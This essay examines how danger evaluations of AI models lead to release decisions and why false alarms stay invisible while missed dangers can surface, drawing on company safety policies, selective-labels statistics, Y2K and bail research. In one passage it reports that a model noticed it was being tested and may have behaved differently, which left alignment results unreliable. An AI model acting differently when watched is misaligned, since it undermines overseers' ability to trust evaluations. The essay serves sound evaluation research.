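# Which AI evaluation errors become visible: false alarms and missed dangers

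## How danger tests of AI models lead to release decisions

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or help someone do, something seriously harmful, such as breaking into a power company's network or growing a pathogen. AI companies run these tests, often with outside help, before they release a new model. Companies and governments rely partly on the results to make highly consequential release decisions, according to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The evaluator, meaning whoever runs the test and states the verdict, can wrongly judge a model safe enough (a missed danger) or wrongly judge it too dangerous (a false alarm).

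Many large developers tie the tests to a published safety policy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in September 2023. Twelve companies published or updated such a policy in 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the policies as nested if-then commitments: if a model's measured capabilities cross a threshold in some area of risk, the company applies safeguards it chose beforehand.

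Suppose a company has just trained a language model called Heron and wants to sell access to it.

### The feared harm and the tasks that stand in for it

The company's staff begin by writing down what could go wrong, who might cause it and how Heron would help them. Engineers call this threat modelling. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers four kinds of danger: attacks on computer systems; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale manipulation of people; and loss of human control over a model. Its definition of severe harm includes any single incident in which a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Heron's makers settle on one risk, that a small gang without an expert hacker could use the model to break into hospital networks and demand ransoms.

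Testing Heron on real hospital networks would be a crime, so the evaluators build 40 practice networks on isolated machines, plant weaknesses like those of real hospitals, and count how many networks Heron can enter. These are proxy tasks, which are safe enough to run and, the evaluators hope, realistic enough to be informative. The gap between proxy and real tasks is wider in biology, because a direct test could mean prompting a model to carry out parts of weapons development. Evaluators there may instead ask the model questions about laboratory work, or run an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a research agenda called the Singapore Consensus, consider uplift studies particularly relevant to malicious use.

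A proxy score is an uncertain measure of the real danger. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that performance on proxy tasks does not always predict real outcomes, especially when a person and a model work together. It proposes measuring how similar tasks are, and extending a finding to less similar tasks only after the proxy has predicted results on similar ones, for example with an out-of-sample R² above 0.25. An R² above 0.25 means that the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in results, and "out-of-sample" means that those results were not used to fit the prediction. A proxy that barely met this threshold would leave nearly three quarters of the variation unexplained.

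Some feared harms get little testing before release. OpenAI holds that monitoring models after release is better suited to many manipulation risks, such as influence campaigns, than testing them beforehand.

### Elicitation

The evaluators now have to get Heron to show what it can do. This effort is called elicitation, and it involves prompts, tools, computing budget and sometimes further training. On the first run, with a plain instruction and one attempt per network, Heron breaks into 4 of the 40 networks. The count rises to 12 when the evaluators connect it to standard hacking software, and to 18 when they then allow ten attempts per network, though the model itself hasn't changed.

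Real evaluators have seen larger jumps in scores. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo performed on a test called CyberSecEval 2. The model at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, which are programming flaws that let data spill into memory where it does not belong. A later project gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

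Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test sets a lower bound on what a model can do. A success proves that the model has the ability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything the model can do. More training or better tools might turn the failure into a success. OpenAI also treats the results of a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use.

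The standard is easier to state for misuse by people: evaluators need to find whatever an attacker could get Heron to do, not everything it could ever do. They have some advantages over attackers, since they may have a version of the model without safety training, which does not refuse dangerous requests, and can train it further on the dangerous task. They lose much of this advantage if the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or if someone steals them. Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 would overlook important lines of attack or draw out too little of what models could do. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model answer several times and keeping the best answer, but judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to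 be low.

Models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. When the outside evaluator Apollo Research examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model remarked on being tested so often that Apollo decided the results were not reliable evidence of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its makers intend. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, cites this case.

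### Threshold, verdict and decision

Before testing began, Heron's makers decided that a score of 20 networks out of 40 would signal danger. OpenAI also sets its thresholds in advance and links them to written tiers. Its second tier for cyberattacks includes models that can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. The third and highest tier includes models that, given tools, can find unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help.

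Heron's score of 18 networks is below the capability threshold of 20. But 18 is a lower bound, and another week of elicitation might add two more. OpenAI has treated models as having reached a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Evaluators who followed that rule would probably flag Heron, while evaluators who required proof of danger would clear it on the same score. The verdict therefore depends partly on the evaluator's flagging threshold, the probability of danger above which the evaluator declares a model dangerous. That threshold is separate from the capability threshold.

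Companies rarely judge a model's danger by test scores alone. OpenAI also weighs expert opinion, attempts by human specialists to misuse the model, and the soundness of the tests, and calls the result a "holistic judgment". In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and took more subjective assessments than the company would like. When a company hedges a verdict in this way, or gives it as a probability, it is harder to say later that the verdict was wrong. The Singapore Consensus recommends that evaluation reports record the system version, the test environment, the tasks, the elicitation procedure, the success criteria and the assumptions that connect behaviour in the test to risk outside it.

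After the verdict, the company decides whether to release Heron to everyone, restrict it to selected users, or keep it inside the company. A company may still release a model judged dangerous after adding safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that Astra was the first model the company judged to meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that the company required stronger safeguards for the release.

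In such cases, the decision depends on the residual risk, the danger that remains once the safeguards are in place. If this risk is above the level OpenAI accepts, the company does not deploy the model until further measures reduce it. Evaluators can therefore judge a safeguarded model's capabilities correctly and still miss a danger because they overrate its filters.

A company that withholds a model from release may still use it internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different protections at each stage. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the Critical level needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

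### Who the evaluators are and who receives their verdicts

Heron's evaluator could be the developer's own team, a hired outside firm, a non-profit organisation or a government institute. An in-house team can test a model while it is still in development. Outsiders usually see it later and depend on the developer for access. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) reports a settled view among academics that deeper access allows closer scrutiny. Government institutes include the UK's AI Security Institute and its counterparts in Japan and South Korea.

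These roles can overlap. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a pilot in which outside organisations work in a secure environment on the company's site and assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The participants are Apollo Research, the company Goodfire, and the non-profits METR and Transluce.

Most verdicts go first to the developer's management. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The company's leaders can approve or reject this advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. Anthropic has a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which receives regular briefings. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request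 an outside review of the company's risk reports, and the company needs the trust's approval for the reviewers it chooses.

The public learns about the test results later, and learns less about them. OpenAI has promised to publish its findings with each release of a frontier model, but this promise does not cover models it never releases. Outsiders also do not routinely check the release decision itself. According to the International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues, there is no established way to validate, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable.

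### The four outcomes and the names of the errors

A verdict on Heron has four possible outcomes, if we ignore hedges and degrees of danger. In the table, "dangerous" means that the model would be dangerous if the company released it as planned, with any safeguards it intended to use.

| | The model is dangerous | The model is not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **The evaluator flags it** | Correct warning | False alarm |
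| **The evaluator clears it** | Missed danger | Correct clearance |

The statistical terms for the two errors, "type I" and "type II", would be convenient, but writers on drug approval disagree about which is which. Williams (2018), in *The Food and Drug Administration's Invisible Victims*, calls it a type I error when the US regulator rejects or delays a safe and effective drug. Cato Institute's *Type I Errors* uses the term for the approval of a harmful product. Both articles argue that the regulator is too cautious, and both quote the same former commissioner in support. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, also use type I for approving a bad product, as does *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, which sets the errors out in a table much like the one above.

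Both usages are reasonable, because which error counts as type I depends on the null hypothesis, the assumption that a test starts from. A type I error is rejecting that assumption when it is true, and a type II error is failing to reject it when it is false. MacEwan University's textbook chapter *Type I and Type II Errors* gives the example of a nuclear reactor. If the starting assumption is that the reactor is safe, turning down a safe reactor is a type I error and approving an unsafe one is a type II error. Drug law requires the manufacturer to show that a drug is safe and effective. Someone who therefore starts by assuming that the drug is unfit will call a bad approval a type I error.

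AI evaluators have no common starting assumption either. One may assume Heron is safe and clear it unless the tests demonstrate danger, while another may assume it is dangerous and flag it unless the tests rule danger out. The same mistake would then be a Type I error for one evaluator and a Type II error for the other, but "missed danger" and "false alarm" mean the same thing for both.

The two errors are discovered in different ways, and either may go unnoticed. Suppose that the evaluators wrongly clear Heron and the company releases it. A stronger test, a break-in that investigators trace back to the model, or a disaster may then expose the mistake. But it may stay hidden if no gang tries to misuse Heron, or if nobody finds out which model the attackers used. Now suppose that the evaluators wrongly flag Heron as dangerous and the company withholds it. The clearest evidence of the mistake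 would be a long period of public use in which no hospital came to harm through Heron, but withholding the model prevents that use. A better test could still reveal the error, or a competitor might release an equally capable model without ill effect, but somebody would have to run the test or make the comparison. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" for records that show outcomes only for the cases that an earlier decision let through. A record of the harm done by released models is one example.

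## When a danger verdict counts as wrong

When evaluators call a model too dangerous to release, they usually make a claim about capability (the model can do a certain thing) and a claim about risk (releasing it would probably cause a certain harm). The company then decides whether to release it. Either claim or the decision can be wrong while the other two are right, and different facts determine whether each one is right.

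### Capability, risk and decision

Suppose the evaluators flag Heron and write that it can break into the networks of poorly defended hospitals. This is a capability claim. Its ground truth, the fact that would settle it, is what Heron can do when someone elicits it well. If Heron broke into a copy of a hospital network, that would confirm the claim, though a failure would not refute it. The copy has to be faithful, because success on a test may not carry over to real attacks. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model which answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity set will probably do about as well on further questions from that set, but that real attacks do not come from a standard set.

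High scores can also mislead. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document for a model that can browse the web and run programs, describes contamination. The model may find the answers to test questions online and score well without having the skill the test is meant to measure. After OpenAI did more to remove contamination from a test on laboratory protocols, its earlier model o3 scored below the 43% that the company had published.

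A risk claim is about the world after release. The evaluators might write that, if the company releases Heron with its planned safeguards, a gang will probably use it to extort money from a hospital within a year. Whether this is true depends on the gangs, the hospitals' defences, the filters, and what criminals could already do without Heron. If Heron can enter the networks, but small gangs already buy stolen passwords cheaply and lack only a safe way to collect the ransom, releasing Heron would add almost nothing to the danger. The evaluators' risk verdict would then be a false alarm, even though they were right about the capability.

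The tests of ChatGPT agent show how much the two claims can differ in biology. OpenAI asked seven experts in biological safety and security to spend three to five hours each with a version of the model that did not refuse dangerous requests. On tasks such as retrieving and troubleshooting laboratory protocols, it performed on average like a specialist. Yet the experts judged that inexperienced users would still need practical laboratory skills and critical judgement. Some of the details the model gave were wrong and could set a semi-experienced person back by months. The experts still considered a resourceful, persistent novice to be the real threat, but the scores alone were far from enough to show that a beginner could now make a weapon. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, likewise treats testing systems and assessing their downstream impact as separate areas of research.

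Whether a decision was right depends on the probability of harm, its size, the cost of preventing it, and what the company could have known at the time. If Heron had a 5% chance of causing $1 billion of damage, the expected loss would be $50 million. A company that gave up $20 million of benefits to avoid this loss would have decided sensibly, even though no damage would have followed in 19 cases out of 20. Someone who put the lost benefits at $80 million would call the same decision a mistake, even if they agreed with the company on every fact about Heron.

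### Verdicts stated as probabilities

Suppose one evaluator gives Heron a 5% chance of causing serious harm within a year, and another gives it 1%. The company releases Heron, and it causes no serious harm that year. The first evaluator gave this outcome a 95% chance and the second gave it 99%, so it favours the second only slightly, by about 1.04 to 1, and does not refute the first.

More releases would provide more evidence. If *n* models carry the same risk and their outcomes are independent, *n* harmless releases favour a 1% risk per model over a 5% risk by (0.99/0.95)ⁿ to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 takes 73 harmless releases.

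| Harmless releases in a row | Probability if the risk is 1% each | Probability if the risk is 5% each | Evidence for 1% over 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 1.04 to 1 |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 17 | 84% | 42% | 2 to 1 |
| 39 | 68% | 14% | 5 to 1 |
| 73 | 48% | 2.4% | 20 to 1 |

Even if the 1% estimate is correct, the chance of 73 harmless releases in a row is only 48%. A single harmful release would favour the 5% estimate by 5 to 1, which cancels the evidence from about 39 harmless ones. These ratios measure only the strength of the new evidence. Someone who at first thought 5% was ten times as likely as 1% would favour 1% by only about 2 to 1 after 73 harmless releases.

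Successive AI models do not meet the conditions of this calculation, because later models are usually more capable and so their risks are not equal. OpenAI explained its caution over ChatGPT agent partly by saying that recent gains in capability might each look minor but could together carry a model over the threshold. A long harmless record of weaker models is therefore little evidence that the next one is safe. By the time a company had released 73 models, the last would have little in common with the first.

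The outcomes are not independent either. Models from one company often share training methods and safeguards, and they face the same potential attackers. If no group has both the skill and the will to build a weapon in a given year, every model released that year will look harmless, even if it could have helped such a group. In the extreme case, where one hidden fact decides every outcome, 73 harmless releases provide only as much evidence as one, a ratio of 1.04 to 1. Several models are also available at once, so a lack of harm from one may only mean that attackers preferred another.

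### "We could not rule it out"

Anthropic and OpenAI both issued danger verdicts in 2025 that expressed their doubts in words instead of percentages. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), designed for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had not determined whether Opus 4 was such a model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some proxy tasks, and that some outside testers found its performance qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before. Anthropic therefore could not rule out that Opus 4 needed the protections.

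This was enough under Anthropic's policy at the time. Anthropic explained in its announcement that a model required the stronger protections if it reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that it was sufficiently far below it. In TIME's article *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said the company was not entirely certain that the model posed severe bioweapon risks.

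Two months later, OpenAI reached a similar verdict when it classified ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological and chemical capability, which it defines as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this and called the classification precautionary. It used nearly the same words when it classified a version of GPT-5.

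These verdicts are hard to prove wrong because they describe what the company knew. If its tests were inconclusive, a company can truthfully say "we could not rule it out" whether the model is dangerous or harmless. If a later study found that Opus 4 was useless to beginners, Anthropic could still correctly reply that it had not known this in May 2025. To show that the verdict was a mistake, a critic would have to show that the evidence available at the time ruled out the danger, or that the company could easily have obtained evidence that would have.

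It would be easier to show that a danger verdict was wrong if companies said beforehand which results would rule the danger out. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind mostly did not. OpenAI, for example, wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, but did not explain how it had reached this conclusion or what would change it. Stein-Perlman's main complaint is that companies clear models without explaining why strong scores are compatible with safety, but the same omission makes a danger verdict difficult to dispute.

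The question of whether Opus 4 could significantly help beginners does have an answer, and in 2025 Anthropic reserved the right to remove the protections if it found that the model fell short of the threshold. But the answer was hard to get. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests that were quick and easy to run, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests alone could not show that it was high. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous too, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, commits the company to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections. A finding about Opus 4 alone would probably change little by then, since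 the company has stronger models to protect.

Critics can still argue that the decision imposed too great a burden. Anthropic released Opus 4 to the public with protections that were mainly security controls and classifiers, separate models that monitor conversations and block dangerous information. The company expected these to block a few legitimate requests and to need moderately more computing power, and in 2026 it judged this burden reasonable. OpenAI's Boaz Barak similarly defended the safeguards on ChatGPT agent, telling Fortune (2025) that the company could not be sure the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". Even a small probability of disaster can justify precautions with such limited drawbacks. The same doubt is a much weaker reason to withhold a model altogether, because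 the public then loses every legitimate use of it.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A precaution can also prevent us from learning whether it was needed. If nobody builds a weapon with Opus 4, the classifiers may have stopped someone, nobody may have tried, or the model may never have been able to help.

Engineers and economists have argued over the same problem since 1 January 2000. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so "00" could mean 1900. During the 1990s, experts warned that systems would fail in 2000, and companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion to $500 billion on repairs. The date passed with little disruption. In *Y2K*, Quiggin recalls that "everyone claimed victory", as sceptics felt vindicated and supporters of the repairs took credit for the quiet outcome.

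The sceptical case rests on places that made few repairs. In *The Y2K scare*, the economist Quiggin (2004) argues that most of the money was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. Eastern European countries did almost nothing, and many small businesses in the United States were unprepared. None of them suffered serious disruption. Quiggin adds that evidence for this view was available in advance. The consultancy Gartner had expected 35% of the failures to occur during 1999, as systems began to process dates in 2000, but nobody reported a critical system failing in 1999. Quiggin concludes that organisations could have waited and fixed whatever broke for most systems.

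Defenders of the repairs replied that less prepared countries depended less on computers or benefited from work done elsewhere. Quiggin rejects the first explanation for a country like Italy, where computers were everywhere, and notes that old systems should have made the problem worse. He answers the second by asking why Australia did not save money by doing what Italy did.

Martyn Thomas argues the other side in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017). A software engineer, he had led the consultancy Deloitte's international work on the problem, so he had a professional stake in it, just as Quiggin had been a public sceptic before 2000. Thomas lists faults that engineers found by setting clocks forward. When a Swedish nuclear utility did this in 1998, the computers shut down the reactor. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates and three of those,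 about 4%, had faults. Some faults survived the repairs. A program used in nine British hospitals miscalculated women's ages from January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome.

Thomas also explains why countries that started repairs late avoided trouble. Repairs to business software cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996, but automated tools eventually cut this to a few cents. Late starters could use these tools, and suppliers had already corrected much of the equipment these countries bought. Italy also made some repairs. In 1999 it spent about $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States, using the number of lines as a rough measure of a country's dependence on technology. These points weaken Quiggin's comparison, but they do not explain why Eastern Europe and so many small businesses had so little trouble.

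The two accounts conflict less when their claims are considered separately. Engineers were right that the fault existed and could disable important systems, and they could demonstrate this before 2000 by changing a clock. The prediction of general collapse was much weaker, and Thomas accepts that consultants, headline writers and others exaggerated the threat. Quiggin would have exempted a few critical systems from the policy of waiting for failures. How much of the spending was justified remains in dispute, and Quiggin reports that neither Australia nor the United States seriously compared the costs with the benefits afterwards.

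An AI developer can collect some of the missing evidence by testing a model without its safeguards, much as the engineers set clocks forward, and by running uplift studies with novices. Anthropic's monitoring of conversations could also show whether anyone persistently tried to get help with a weapon. If hardly anyone did, the classifiers would deserve little credit for the absence of attacks, though they may have deterred people from trying.

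### Bad judgement and bad luck

An evaluator may test an AI model carefully, put the risk at 1% and clear it, and a gang may still use it to attack a hospital. Another may skip half the tests, clear the model and see nothing go wrong. Blaming the first evaluator and praising the second solely because of the results is what psychologists call outcome bias. A fairer standard is whether the verdict fitted the evidence the evaluator had or could reasonably have obtained.

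Stein-Perlman describes a case in which Meta concluded from its own tests that a model had no dangerous hacking abilities. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation and got much higher scores. Stein-Perlman agrees that the model was not dangerous, but thinks Meta's tests gave the company no good reason to conclude this.

Guenier (2000), in *Y2K aftermath*, applies the same reasoning to the companies that made no repairs and came to no harm, and considers them lucky. Guenier compares the repairs to fire insurance, which is not a waste of money just because the house never burns down. But the comparison assumes that the cost of the repairs was in proportion to the risk, which Quiggin disputes. Insurers can set a fair price because they have records of many fires. There were no such records for the year 2000 problem, nor are there any for a new kind of AI model.

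Evaluators could use this distinction to excuse every miss by saying, after any disaster, that the risk really was 1% and they were unlucky. One disaster cannot prove them wrong, but a few would soon make the excuse implausible. Suppose an evaluator clears 20 models and puts the risk of each at 1%. If the estimates are correct and the outcomes independent, the probability that two or more of the models cause serious harm is about 1.7%, and for three or more it is about 0.1%. An evaluator who overstates the danger can defend that estimate for much longer, since even 73 harmless releases would leave doubt about whether it was too high. Shared causes complicate both calculations, because if one flaw in a company's filters affects three models, three disasters may stem from a single mistake.

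Reviewers can examine how an evaluator reached a verdict, whether or not any harm has followed. They can ask which tools the model had, how many attempts it was allowed, and what result the evaluator had said would change the verdict. The number of attempts can greatly change a score. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated it with several attempts allowed and got about 0.72. An evaluator who allowed a model one attempt, knowing that attackers could make hundreds, could not blame a resulting miss on luck. Reviewers need records to establish this, but Stein-Perlman found that companies published too little about their elicitation for outsiders to tell how badly they were underestimating their models.

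## Why the harm record covers only released models

Only released models build up a record of harm or harmless use, so AI evaluators cannot check their judgments that a model is dangerous against what happens later. A weather service can check its storm warnings this way because the weather arrives whether or not anyone issued a warning.

### Selective labels and worst-case bounds

In the term "selective labels", a label is the known outcome of a case. The standard example comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017). A court finds out whether a defendant would fail to return for trial only if the judge releases the defendant. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) add the example of a lender, who sees repayment outcomes only for people who received a loan. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing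 evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that evaluation is difficult because the data come from the same decision system that researchers want to improve.

Let Y be 1 if a model would be dangerous once released as planned, and 0 if it would not. Let R be 1 if the company releases the model and 0 if it withholds it. Every model has a value of Y, including the models that stay inside the company. Assume for the moment that the danger of a released model always comes to light. The company can then estimate P(Y=1 | R=1), the share of released models that are dangerous, from its own history. That history contains nothing about P(Y=1 | R=0), the share of withheld models that are dangerous, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The share of all models that are dangerous depends on both:

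P(Y=1) = P(Y=1 | R=1) × P(R=1) + P(Y=1 | R=0) × P(R=0)

Suppose a company trains 100 models, releases 75, and finds that 5 of those are dangerous. The share of all its models that are dangerous could be anywhere from 5%, if all 25 withheld models are harmless, to 30%, if all 25 are dangerous. Economists call these two figures worst-case bounds. They are 25 percentage points apart because the company withheld 25% of its models. Sampling error shrinks as data accumulate, but this range would be just as wide after 1,000 models if the company kept withholding a quarter of them.

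Missing outcomes are also easy to mistake for good ones. Liu and colleagues write the observed data as ZY\*, where Y\* is the true outcome and Z is 1 if somebody observes it and 0 if nobody does. A zero can therefore mean that nothing bad happened or that nobody could have seen it happen. A public list of AI incidents has the same ambiguity, because it would have no entry for Heron whether Heron were harmless or dangerous but never released.

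### Two evaluators and their records

Suppose evaluators A and B each judge the same 100 models, 20 of which are dangerous. A flags 25 models, including 15 of the dangerous ones, and misses the other 5. B flags 60, including all 20 dangerous ones. Each evaluator's company withholds the models that its evaluator flags. One in five missed dangers becomes visible, and none of the false alarms do.

A has made 15 errors (10 false alarms and 5 missed dangers), and B has made 40, all false alarms. A can expect one of its errors to become public, though, and B can expect none. The table adds two evaluators who do not test.

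| Evaluator | Models flagged | False alarms | Missed dangers | All errors | Errors expected to surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 1 |
| B | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Clears everything | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Flags everything | 100 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 0 |

Ranking the four evaluators by their public errors would put B level with the evaluator who flags everything, and both ahead of A. Public errors do identify the evaluator who clears everything. If each of the 20 dangers that evaluator missed has an independent one-in-five chance of surfacing, the probability that none does is only about 1%. For A, who missed 5 dangers, the probability is 33%, so A also has a fair chance of having no public errors.

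A's staff will most likely conclude that they should be stricter. They see 75 releases and one failure, look for the cause of that failure, and perhaps find that they allowed the model too few attempts. They have no similar record of any of their 10 false alarms. If they adopted B's rule, the visible failures would stop and the change would look like a success, even though total errors rose from 15 to 40. The change might still be right, because B's rule avoids 5 missed dangers and adds 30 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a missed danger is more than six times as bad as a false alarm. But A's staff could not work this out from their own history, because they would not know how many false alarms the change had added.

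B's staff see 40 releases and no harm. They are flagging three times as many models as they should, but they would see the same record if their tests were superb. Even if B knew the outcome of every released model, it could conclude only that it had made between 0 and 60 errors. If all 5 of A's missed dangers surfaced, the same calculation would give A between 5 and 30 errors. A's range lies entirely within B's, so no one could tell from the outcomes alone which evaluator was more accurate.

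A bank in B's position could lend to a few applicants it would normally reject and accept any losses as the cost of finding out whether they would repay. B's company could likewise release a few flagged models, chosen at random, but one in three of those models is dangerous, and releasing one might lead to an attack on a hospital.

### Assumptions that would fill the gap

Analysts often fill in missing outcomes by assuming that the unseen cases resemble the seen ones. Liu and colleagues use a standard version of this assumption, "missing at random", which holds if, among cases with the same recorded attributes, whether an outcome was observed is unrelated to what the outcome is. They also require overlap, meaning that every kind of case has some chance of being observed. When both conditions hold, an analyst can estimate outcomes across all cases by giving extra weight to the observed cases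 that resemble the missing ones.

Both conditions would be plausible if a company had ten models that each broke into 15 of the practice hospital networks, released eight, and shelved two because it ran short of computing power. The two shelved models would probably be about as dangerous as the other eight. This is less likely when a company withholds a model because evaluators judged it dangerous. Some of the signs behind that judgment, such as an expert's unease after a day of trying to misuse the model, may never enter the data.

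Overlap fails completely if the company withholds every model that breaks into 20 or more networks, because there are then no outcomes from released models with such scores for an analyst to weight more heavily. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) similarly argues that standard corrections for biased samples often fail under selective labels, even when the data include everything that influenced the decision. It proposes using cases on which experts consistently agree to infer the missing outcomes from their agreement. Applied to AI models, this method would count a unanimous danger verdict as correct, so it could never reveal a false alarm that all evaluators shared.

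A more modest assumption is that evaluators do at least as well as chance, so that withheld models are at least as likely to be dangerous as released ones. Of the 75 models A released, 5 are dangerous, or 6.7%. If the rate is at least as high among the 25 withheld models, at least 2 of them are dangerous. A has then raised between 0 and 23 false alarms, which is only slightly narrower than the range of 0 to 25 without the assumption.

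An evaluator who ignores the gap can become steadily more confident in a bad rule. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a small example that can be told as a story about loans. Nine out of ten applicants are of one type and the tenth is of another, and all ten would repay. The bank's prediction model initially rates the rarer type slightly higher, so the bank lends only to that type, and every borrower repays. After the bank retrains the model on these loans, it predicts with as much confidence as its settings permit that the rarer type repays and the common type does not, which is mathematically as far from the right answer as it can get. If the bank had seen all ten outcomes, retraining would have removed the initial difference in ratings.

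Valdrighi and colleagues propose a partial remedy of training on the real outcomes of accepted cases and a pessimistic estimate for rejected ones. The possible error then depends on how many cases the decision-maker rejects and how much is known about each. If we know only that a rejected case's probability lies between 0 and 1, the method guarantees very little.

### What strict judges can learn from lenient ones

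Bail researchers have used differences between judges to learn something from selective labels without guessing the missing outcomes. Lakkaraju and colleagues call this method contraction.

Suppose a courthouse randomly assigns 100 defendants to a lenient judge and another 100 to a strict one. The lenient judge releases 90, and 18 of them fail to appear for trial. The strict judge releases 80, and 14 fail to appear. To test whether an algorithm would choose better than the strict judge, an analyst has it rank the 90 people the lenient judge released by risk, since their outcomes are all known. Removing the ten riskiest leaves 80, the same number the strict judge released. If 7 of the ten removed had failed to appear, the remaining 80 include 11 failures, compared with the strict judge's 14. The algorithm has then done better than the strict judge, in a comparison that uses only observed outcomes.

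The random assignment makes the two groups of defendants alike on average, including in ways that aren't on file, such as how they behaved in court. Without it, the strict judge might have received harder cases.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied the method to 758,027 decisions about people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released nearly three quarters of these defendants, and about 15% of those released failed to appear. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed more people than the most lenient fifth, and the researchers found by contraction that an algorithm could match their failure rate while jailing only about half as many extra people. Their best-known estimates are that, with the algorithm's ranking, the city could have cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or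 jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without more failures.

Contraction alone cannot produce those larger estimates. Jailing fewer people means releasing some whom the judges had jailed, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. The researchers estimated their outcomes from those of released defendants with similar histories, which again assumes that the jailed defendants were like the released ones.

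A judge might also object that an apparent mistake reflects something the researchers could not see. The UChicago Crime Lab (2024) addressed this objection in a report on the same New York data, using a method developed by the economist Ashesh Rambachan. The method assumes that the judge predicts accurately, weighs the harms of jail and of failures to appear according to some personal preference, and may know things about the case that are not in the data. The analyst then checks whether any such preference and private knowledge could explain the judge's decisions. If none could, the judge is making systematic mistakes. Courthouse News reports that Rambachan analyzed the 758,027 decisions and found that at least 20% of the judges make such mistakes. The figure is a minimum because the other judges' decisions could reflect either good private information or errors that cannot be detected from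 the data.

Contraction therefore needs many similar cases, assigned more or less at random to deciders who differ enough in strictness. It works best when the most lenient decider has handled a great many cases. None of these conditions holds for frontier AI models, the most capable available at a given time.

A leading developer releases a handful of frontier models a year, each usually more capable than the last, so there is no large pool of similar cases. No one assigns models to evaluators at random, either. A company's own staff test its models, and outside evaluators test what developers give them. Some companies are probably stricter than others, but they are judging different models with different safeguards. If a lenient company's models caused more harm, the reason might be its leniency, weaker filters, or more users.

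Having several evaluators judge the same model would not solve this. They might disagree about Heron, but the company makes only one decision about its release, so only one outcome can be observed. In New York, the strict and lenient judges each had their own defendants, so researchers could count the consequences of both kinds of decision. They also had many failures to count, because missed court dates are common and tolerable. A responsible government would not allow a series of severe AI incidents in order to compare evaluators.

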